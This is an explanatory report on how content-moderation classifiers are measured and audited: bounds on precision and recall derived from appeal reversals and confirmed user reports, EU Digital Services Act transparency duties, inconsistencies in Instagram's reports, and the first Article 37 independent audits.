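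Let D be the number of posts a classifier removed, F the number it removed wrongly and R the number the platform restored after an appeal. If the platform restores a post only when its removal was wrong, every restored post is one of the wrongful removals, so

R ≤ F

The number of wrongful removals, F, is unknown, but it is therefore at least R, which the platform already knows. This holds even if few people appeal, although R is then much smaller than F.

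Some reversals may not reflect a real error. A platform might restore a post as a goodwill gesture, for example. If ε is the share of such reversals, then

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

Now suppose the platform set itself an error budget b, the largest share of removals that may be wrong. It has missed this target if

(1 − ε) × R / D > b

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that made one million removals and reversed 47,000 of them. Its error budget was 3%, which allows 30,000 wrongful removals. The platform met this target only if at least 17,000 of the reversals, or about 36.2%, did not correct real errors. Anyone who thinks this unlikely can conclude, without labelling any posts, that the platform missed its target.

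Precision was at most 95.3% if all the reversals corrected real errors. If one in ten wrongful removals led to a successful appeal, there would have been 470,000 wrongful removals and precision would have been 53%.

The number of reversals can only grow, so the platform does not have to wait for the appeal period to end. In the example, the count passes 30,000 after about 64% of the eventual reversals. If the eventual total were 150,000, the count would pass 30,000 after only 20% of them.

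### When the minimum is valid

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every counted reversal concerns one of the D removals. A January total may include posts that the platform removed in December, so the platform has to trace each reversal back to its removal.
- The platform counts each removal at most once.
- The second reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same version of the policy just as strictly. If a user wins by supplying a film clip that explains a quotation, the reviewer has made a new decision on new evidence. The method also does not work for a platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt.
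- Any reversals that were not real errors make up no more than the assumed share ε.
- The platform set the target before it knew the results, and the target applies to this particular set of removals. If it was a long-run average or an aspiration, exceeding it once does not mean that the platform missed it.

"Wrong" here means wrong under the platform's own policy, so a platform can apply an unfair policy perfectly and have no reversals.

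Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely reason for an apparent breach. A platform's list of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts it restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. They recommend checking for this before blaming the classifier.

Keeping reversals within the budget does not prove that a platform's removals are accurate. A platform with 20,000 reversals could have made 25,000 wrongful removals or 250,000. A platform can also reduce its reversals by rejecting more appeals, which makes its record look better without restoring the wrongly removed posts.

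Sometimes the test cannot detect a breach. For example, if users can appeal only 2% of removals, the reversal rate cannot exceed 2%, so it will always be within a 3% budget. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as uninformative rather than as evidence that they stayed within the budget.

Comparing the reversals with the results of a random sample does not test quality, as Agarwal and colleagues found after starting with this approach. Suppose the share of wrongful removals rises from 3% to 10%. A sound sample will then give an estimate of around 10%, usually with an upper limit somewhat above that. Since the genuine reversals cannot exceed the real 10%, they will rarely exceed the upper limit, however bad the classifier becomes. If they do, the likely cause is a faulty sample or faulty records, which is useful to know but does not show that moderation got worse.

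### Confirmed reports and the limit on recall

User reports do for missed harm what appeals do for wrongful removals. Let C be the number of posts that the platform first left up and later removed because a user's report was justified. If a share δ of these were not really misses, the platform missed at least (1 − δ) × C harmful posts. With T correct removals, this gives

recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ) × C)

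In the paper's example, there are one million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses. If every removal was correct and every confirmed miss was real, recall cannot be higher than 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Subtracting the 47,000 reversed removals lowers the limit to 87.2%. Both limits are below the 95% target, which could be met only if about 62% of the confirmed misses were not real.

The main weakness is that T has to include every correct removal of this kind of content, whichever system made it. Leaving out a system makes recall look worse than it is. For example, if a second system had correctly removed another two million posts, the limit would rise to 3,000,000 / 3,140,000, or 95.5%, and the platform could have met its target.

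As with appeals, a low number of reports does not prove that a classifier makes few errors. People who cannot recognise coded hate will not report it, so the upper limit on recall based on reports may stay high for the same content that classifiers miss.

The paper is theoretical and reports no test on real records. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reversals may be far below the error budget everywhere, in which case the appeals test would never detect a breach. They cite European Commission figures from February 2026 showing that users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' complaint systems and that the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. These totals combine many platforms and kinds of decision, so they can't show whether any one platform missed a target.

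Platforms also uphold some removals that they should reverse. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People presumably take the stronger cases to these bodies, so the rate for all rejected appeals may be much lower. Any wrongly upheld removals make R too small, which weakens the test but doesn't invalidate it.

### What platforms have to publish

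Outsiders can apply these methods only if platforms publish the numbers. Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires providers that use automated moderation to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems. Under Article 42(2)(c), very large platforms (those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) must break the accuracy indicators down by official language. Article 15(1)(d), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also requires platforms to report how many decisions they reversed after complaints.

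The Act does not define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that it should mean precision and recall, because plain accuracy is uninformative when harm is rare. They linked each kind of error to a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A false positive interferes with freedom of expression, while missed hate speech exposes people to discrimination. The cost of measuring recall affects a third right, the freedom to conduct a business, which is one reason they looked for a cheaper way to sample.

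They also warned against reporting only a combined score such as F1. A classifier with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 (72%) as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but it leaves up far more harmful posts and removes far fewer harmless ones.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since introduced standard reporting templates, which became mandatory on 1 July 2025. Very large platforms must report on each half-year within two months of its end. They may publish corrected versions if they mark them clearly, and they must keep every version public for at least five years.

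Agarwal and colleagues explain that the template asks for "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and the method used to calculate them. The wording is odd, since recall also depends on harmful content that the platform did not remove. But platforms must now disclose whether their figures come from a sample, from complaints or from something else.

The template still does not specify how platforms should measure accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of removals that were not reversed on appeal. With one million removals and 47,000 reversals, its accuracy would be 95.3%. If it granted only half as many appeals, its accuracy would rise to 97.65%, even though its removal decisions had not improved. Comparing this figure with the number of reversals would also be pointless, because the platform used that number to calculate it.

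Platforms also do not have to declare an accuracy target in advance. They report only the accuracy they achieved, so the appeals test has no error budget to compare the reversals with. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target for a defined set of decisions, along with the date they set it and a statement that they set it independently of the complaints. Platforms would also have to report reversals of those decisions. A half-year count is not enough, because some of its reversals may concern removals from the previous half-year.

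A platform that has to declare a target might choose an easy one. In the example, 47,000 reversals would fall within an error budget of 10%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to publish the targets they use internally and to give a reason for any change. A regulator would still need a way to find out what those targets are. Separate targets for every policy, country, language and product would also be a considerable burden, so Agarwal and colleagues would require them only where there are enough decisions for the test to be informative.

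### Inconsistencies in Instagram's reports

Published figures are useful only if they agree with each other. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) checked Instagram's first four transparency reports under the Digital Services Act by comparing totals with their parts, the reports with other disclosures, and each report with the previous one.

In the first report, Meta stated that it had removed about 76.3 million pieces of content from Instagram, but the listed categories added up to only 4.9 million. The remaining 71.4 million removals were not necessarily an arithmetic error, because the total included "other violations", but readers could not tell what they were. The second report added a category for spam, which made up 80% of its removals, so much of the unexplained content in the first may have been spam too. The gap was much smaller in the later reports.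 Sekwenz and colleagues put it at 147,746 for the fourth, although the categories in their own table leave only 92,702 unexplained.

The researchers then compared the account terminations in the reports with those in the DSA Transparency Database.

| Report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9,506,546 | 109,919 |
| Second | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 |
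| Third | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 |
| Fourth | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 |

The database opened only in late September 2023, so the first row is not a fair comparison. The other rows are harder to explain, especially as the database had fewer terminations than the second and third reports but more than the fourth. Different definitions may partly explain the gaps, since the reports refer to account terminations and the database to account restrictions. Meta also stated in its risk assessment that it generated some database entries afterwards from its logs. A researcher who used the database to study account closures could reach quite different conclusions from one who used the reports.

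Removals of content also fell, from 76.3 million in the first report to 37.0 million, 12.1 million and finally 6.8 million. The reports did not explain why. In the category figures, spam accounted for about 98% of the fall between the second and third reports. There may have been less spam, or Meta may have removed less of it or counted it differently. The number of removals alone isn't enough to tell which, because it measures neither prevalence nor recall.

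The accuracy figures were no easier to compare. Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an accuracy of 98.6% and an error rate of 1.4%. The two companies may have measured different things, so Instagram's classifiers were not necessarily six times worse. Instagram's figure could be the share of all automatic removals that were overturned, or the share of appeals that succeeded. Suppose a platform makes one million automatic removals and users appeal 50,000 of them. If 8.4% of the removals were overturned, there were 84,000 reversals, so the platform must have made some on its own initiative, and at least 8.4% of the removals were wrongful. If 8.4% of the appeals succeeded, there were 4,200 reversals, and at least 0.42% of the removals were wrongful.

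Sekwenz and colleagues treat inconsistencies as possible signs of poor reporting that need investigating. The inconsistencies do not measure how many posts Instagram wrongly removed or left up. The study covers one platform before the standard templates became mandatory, and the researchers expect later reports to be easier to compare. The templates should help with differences in categories and reporting periods, but they will not make an accuracy figure based on a random sample comparable to one based on complaints.

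## Independent audits required by law

Readers of Instagram's reports cannot tell what its 8.4% overturn rate measures, but someone with access to Meta's records could. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act gives an independent auditor that access at least once a year, though only for very large platforms and search engines. Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit* reproduces the article, which sets out who may audit and what the report must contain. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds rules on criteria, evidence and sampling.

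### From appointment to reply

The company chooses and pays the auditors and must check that they are independent. The auditors must not have sold the company other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and may not sell it any in the 12 months after it. They may not tie their fee to the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Private tests of a moderation system count as a connected service, so a firm that measured a classifier's accuracy for a platform in spring cannot audit that platform in the autumn of the same year.

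Before the audit starts, the company gives the auditors a description of its internal controls, the measurements and benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance, and an explanation of its algorithmic systems. It must then give them access to its data, test environments, staff and premises, as far as the audit requires. This includes access to personal data and the records of outside contractors, such as firms that moderate content.

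The auditors base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. Suppose a platform aims for at least 80% of its automatic removals to be correct, and the auditors find that 82% are. If they accept the benchmark but think it should be higher, their conclusion is "positive with comments". A platform that measures accuracy by its reversals on appeal may calculate the figure correctly, but the auditors must also check whether errors or omissions make published figures misleading, which gives them grounds to object.

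Auditors must always test the company's internal controls and analyse information about each obligation. They have to test an algorithmic system itself only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider a test necessary. With a hate speech classifier, they might test a control by checking that the platform's quality team labelled its weekly sample of removals. To test the classifier itself, they would have to label a sample themselves or run their own inputs through it. The regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but does not create a duty, recommends that audits of algorithmic systems include tests, for example to reproduce accuracy indicators independently.

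Auditors need a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence in their conclusions. The regulation tells them to consider the risk that the company breaks a rule, the risk that its controls miss the problem and the risk that the auditors miss it too. It gives no formula, but accountants commonly multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

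If the inherent risk is 50% and the control risk is 40%, auditors who want an audit risk of 5% can accept a detection risk of 25%. If the controls catch nothing, they can accept only 10%, so they have to test more.

The auditors then reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so it does not distinguish one minor breach from twenty serious ones. The audit report on the Google Play store (Google, 2025) also lists grades for partial compliance, but these still count as negative.

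If the opinion is not positive, the audit report must recommend specific measures. Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the company must adopt an implementation report that sets out its plans, or explains why it rejects a recommendation and what it has done instead. Some companies also respond to conclusions that came with no recommendations, as X (2025) did for a "positive with comments" conclusion on dispute bodies. Companies must publish their audit reports within three months of the audit, according to EUR-Lex, and supervisors can take the results into account.

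### What each level of access can establish

An auditor's conclusions about a classifier depend on what the company lets her examine.

| Access | What she can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | The written policy, the intended threshold and the planned checks | Whether the classifier in use follows them |
| Queries only | How particular changes to an input affect the score or flag | Error rates on real traffic, and what inside the model caused an error |
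| Logs and random samples of decisions | Precision, recall, the false positive rate and how often reviewers overturn flags | Which training data or internal features led to the errors |
| The model and its training data | Possible shortcuts and the effects of removing them | Error rates in use, unless she also has a sample of real traffic |

Documents can show that a safeguard exists but not that anyone uses it. Rotterdam's fraud model came with a bias-detection script that the city never ran. An auditor who had only the code might have counted the script as a control, but logs would have shown that it had produced no results.

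An auditor who can only query a classifier can find that the word "gay" raises a score, as Hartmann and colleagues did, and can prove that a particular input gets the wrong label. But she cannot see how many real posts are affected, and she can miss a failure that occurs only with a phrase she did not think to send. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues titled *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

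Logs and samples of posts are the most useful evidence of how often a classifier is wrong. The samples have to include unflagged posts, and the logs have to record which model version and threshold applied to each decision. Without that record, an auditor might combine one model's errors from January with those of the model that replaced it in March.

An auditor may need the model and its training data to find out why a classifier makes errors. She could, for example, count how many training posts containing "football" are labelled hateful, then retrain the classifier without the dataset they came from and see which errors disappear. Even then, a feature that looks like a shortcut may really be connected with harm.

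An audited company can supply explanations that do not match its deployed system, whatever level of access auditors have, so auditors need a way to verify that their evidence reflects that system. The delegated regulation accounts for this possibility by defining misstatements to include errors and omissions in the test environment that a company provides.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that TikTok gave some users false reasons for recommending videos. For accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok explained 34% of the recommended videos by saying that the user had commented on similar ones. The study concerned recommendations, not moderation, but an auditor who relied on a company's account of its classifier could be misled in the same way.

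### What the first auditors did

In late 2024, 19 companies published the first audit reports. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that large accounting firms conducted most of the audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting.

These reports rest partly on the companies' own statements. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) opens with a list of the obligations management believes it met, and the accountants' report follows. A report from X (2025) also contains a management statement.

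Holznagel mainly criticises auditors for leaving out obligations that the European Commission was investigating. For Facebook, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main duties to send statements of reasons, submit them to the public database and handle complaints. The audit therefore gave no assurance on several rules meant to protect users from wrongful removals. EY argued that the Commission might have significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen.

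This is a reason for caution but only a weak reason to stop. Auditors give an opinion on the evidence they have, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Under the delegated regulation, outside signs of a problem can raise reasonable doubts, which require auditors to test. Holznagel thinks an official investigation should count as such a sign. FTI audited X's risk assessments even though the Commission was investigating them, and reported seeing no evidence of a robust and effective process.

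The accountants were also reluctant to interpret the law. EY's agreement with Meta excluded legal interpretation, so EY mostly copied the Act's wording and added Meta's definitions where they existed. Facebook, for example, defined a timely decision on a complaint as one made within 72 hours. Holznagel argues that auditors who accept such definitions are checking whether the company complies with its own reading of the Act. The delegated regulation encourages this by basing the audit criteria on the company's benchmarks, though he thinks that rule covers compatible measurements and not the meaning of the law.

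Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube treated rules on recommendations, minors and advertising. EY tested whether users could control YouTube's recommendations by comparing them before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the settings were available and easy to reach. KPMG could not establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audited period.

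TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting figures. This suggests that a platform can look worse when its auditor is honest about the audit's limits, though with only four reports it is hard to separate the auditors' habits from real differences between platforms. The researchers saw only the public versions, and confidential annexes may contain details of the tests.

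### Whether anyone tested a classifier

None of the three analyses of the first reports describes an auditor measuring the precision or recall of a classifier that detects harmful behaviour. The closest examples concern keyword blocking and age classification. KPMG tested whether TikTok's moderation system blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords, a task that does not require a trained model. EY stated that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how YouTube sorts minors from adults, but published no method or accuracy figure.

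Solarova and colleagues did not examine the rules on content moderation, so they could have missed relevant tests. But EY states in its YouTube report that it gives no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other reports, in KPMG's on TikTok and in Deloitte's on LinkedIn. Readers therefore cannot treat a positive conclusion in these reports as assurance that a classifier works, even if the auditors tested it.

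### How much 25 items can show

The auditors' samples were also too small to measure most classifier errors. Sekwenz and colleagues report that EY typically checked 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from. If it found a problem, it checked at least 15 more. The reports do not specify what EY looked for in each item, but suppose that an auditor checked a classifier's removals this way. If a share e of all removals is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is

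(1 − e)ⁿ

A classifier that is wrong 3% of the time has a 47% chance of getting through 25 items without an error, and one that is wrong 10% of the time still has a 7% chance. A sample of 25 with no errors rules out only error rates above about 11%, with 95% confidence. One error among 40 items gives almost exactly the same limit, which may be why EY adds 15 items.

A sample of 25 items can be enough for a process that works the same way every time, such as sending an automatic receipt to someone who reports a post. But a classifier's errors vary by language, dialect and subject, and 25 items spread over the EU's 24 official languages is only about one per language. The sample is also almost useless for detecting missed harm. If 0.1% of the posts left up are harmful, a sample of 25 of them has only a 2.5% chance of including even one harmful post.

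KPMG and Deloitte disclosed less about their methods than EY. KPMG took larger samples where it saw more risk. Deloitte used both statistical and non-statistical sampling without explaining when it used each, and referred to mathematical models without naming them. In its audit of the online shop Zalando, Deloitte tested 16 notices. The delegated regulation requires auditors to choose a representative sample and justify its size, but sets no minimum size.

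Sekwenz and colleagues propose that auditors take random samples of content and have at least two people label each item, using written criteria for the risk in question. The auditors would measure how often the two agree, and a team of experts would settle disagreements. Auditors would sample content from before moderation to see what users upload, and from after it to see what the platform misses. They need the company's help to get the pre-moderation samples, because outsiders cannot collect posts that the platform has already removed.

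Some platforms already collect samples that auditors could use. Snapchat checks a random sample every day to estimate the prevalence of content that breaks its rules. YouTube has people review samples of videos to estimate how many violations its systems have missed. Auditors could relabel part of these samples without seeing the original labels, which would test the platforms' reviewers as well as their classifiers.

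### The 2026 reports

Two years later, auditors were still leaving out matters under investigation. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that KPMG declined to assess TikTok's measures on protecting minors, transparency and tools for reporting illegal content. In its audit of the online marketplace Shein, Deloitte excluded seven potential risks, which partly concerned the recommendation system. It explained that information about the Commission's proceedings was confidential.

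FTI was again more critical. AliExpress, another marketplace, had rated its fraud risk as "very low", but FTI concluded that the company had not shown its measures were effective enough against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products. FTI also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected its reasons for not checking every user's age. In these findings FTI judged whether safeguards work, which the first EY reports mostly avoided, but the findings do not show how many illegal products a particular classifier missed.

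### Rules outside the EU

British and American rules apply to classifiers to different degrees. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has rules on proactive detection technology, which finds harmful content before anyone reports it and includes moderation classifiers. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits of large AI developers from 2028. These audits would presumably cover the classifiers around a chatbot if the developer relies on them as a safeguard. California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. A register can help a company or regulator find an auditor and check who is responsible for a report, but it does not by itself require anyone to test a classifier.

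### Independence and cost

An auditor who expects up to ten years of work from a platform has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for each audit does not depend on the result. Solarova and colleagues warn that auditors may become financially dependent on the companies they examine.

The evidence so far is mixed. FTI criticised X in X's *Independent Audit* (2024), and by 2025 BDO had replaced FTI as X's auditor. AliExpress switched from KPMG in 2024 to FTI, which then criticised it. The sources do not explain either change. FTI's reports at least show that an auditor can criticise a platform that pays it, though Holznagel notes that X may have complied less than other platforms.

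Solarova and colleagues mention rotating auditors and publicly funded audit bodies as possible remedies. A regulator could also choose the auditor in the platform's place and bill the platform, so that taxpayers would not pay. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

The researchers mainly propose that outsiders test platforms with simulated users, which they can do without the company's permission or money. In one example, accounts posing as teenagers and adults with the same interests use a platform for 20 days, and the auditor counts the personalised advertisements each group sees. The researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors if the teenage accounts do not see significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adult accounts. But with too few accounts, the auditor could miss a real difference and wrongly accuse the platform.

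An auditor could test a moderation classifier in a similar way by posting pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Posting real hate on a live platform could harm the people who see it, so she would again depend on the company, in this case for a test environment. She also cannot learn from simulated users whether the company keeps proper records or trains its reviewers. Solarova and colleagues therefore want outside tests to supplement conventional audits.

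Cost is a weaker objection to auditing very large platforms than to auditing small ones. Having two people label each of 10,000 posts in each official EU language would double the earlier estimate to about 2,400 hours. Paying one full-time employee for roughly a year and a half is a small expense for a very large platform. Long videos, legal disputes and expert analysis of the model would add to the cost. A small forum could not afford such an audit, but Article 37 does not apply to small forums.

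Without a legal duty, access depends on what a company allows. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute extensive access to the safeguards around GPT-5.6, while Rotterdam's critics obtained crucial records only because the city released them by accident. A mandatory audit gives auditors the right to ask for unflagged posts, which they could use to measure recall, but the first auditors mostly did not do so. Article 37 already lets the Commission set rules on audit methods, so it could amend the delegated regulation to require auditors to label random samples of flagged and unflagged posts.
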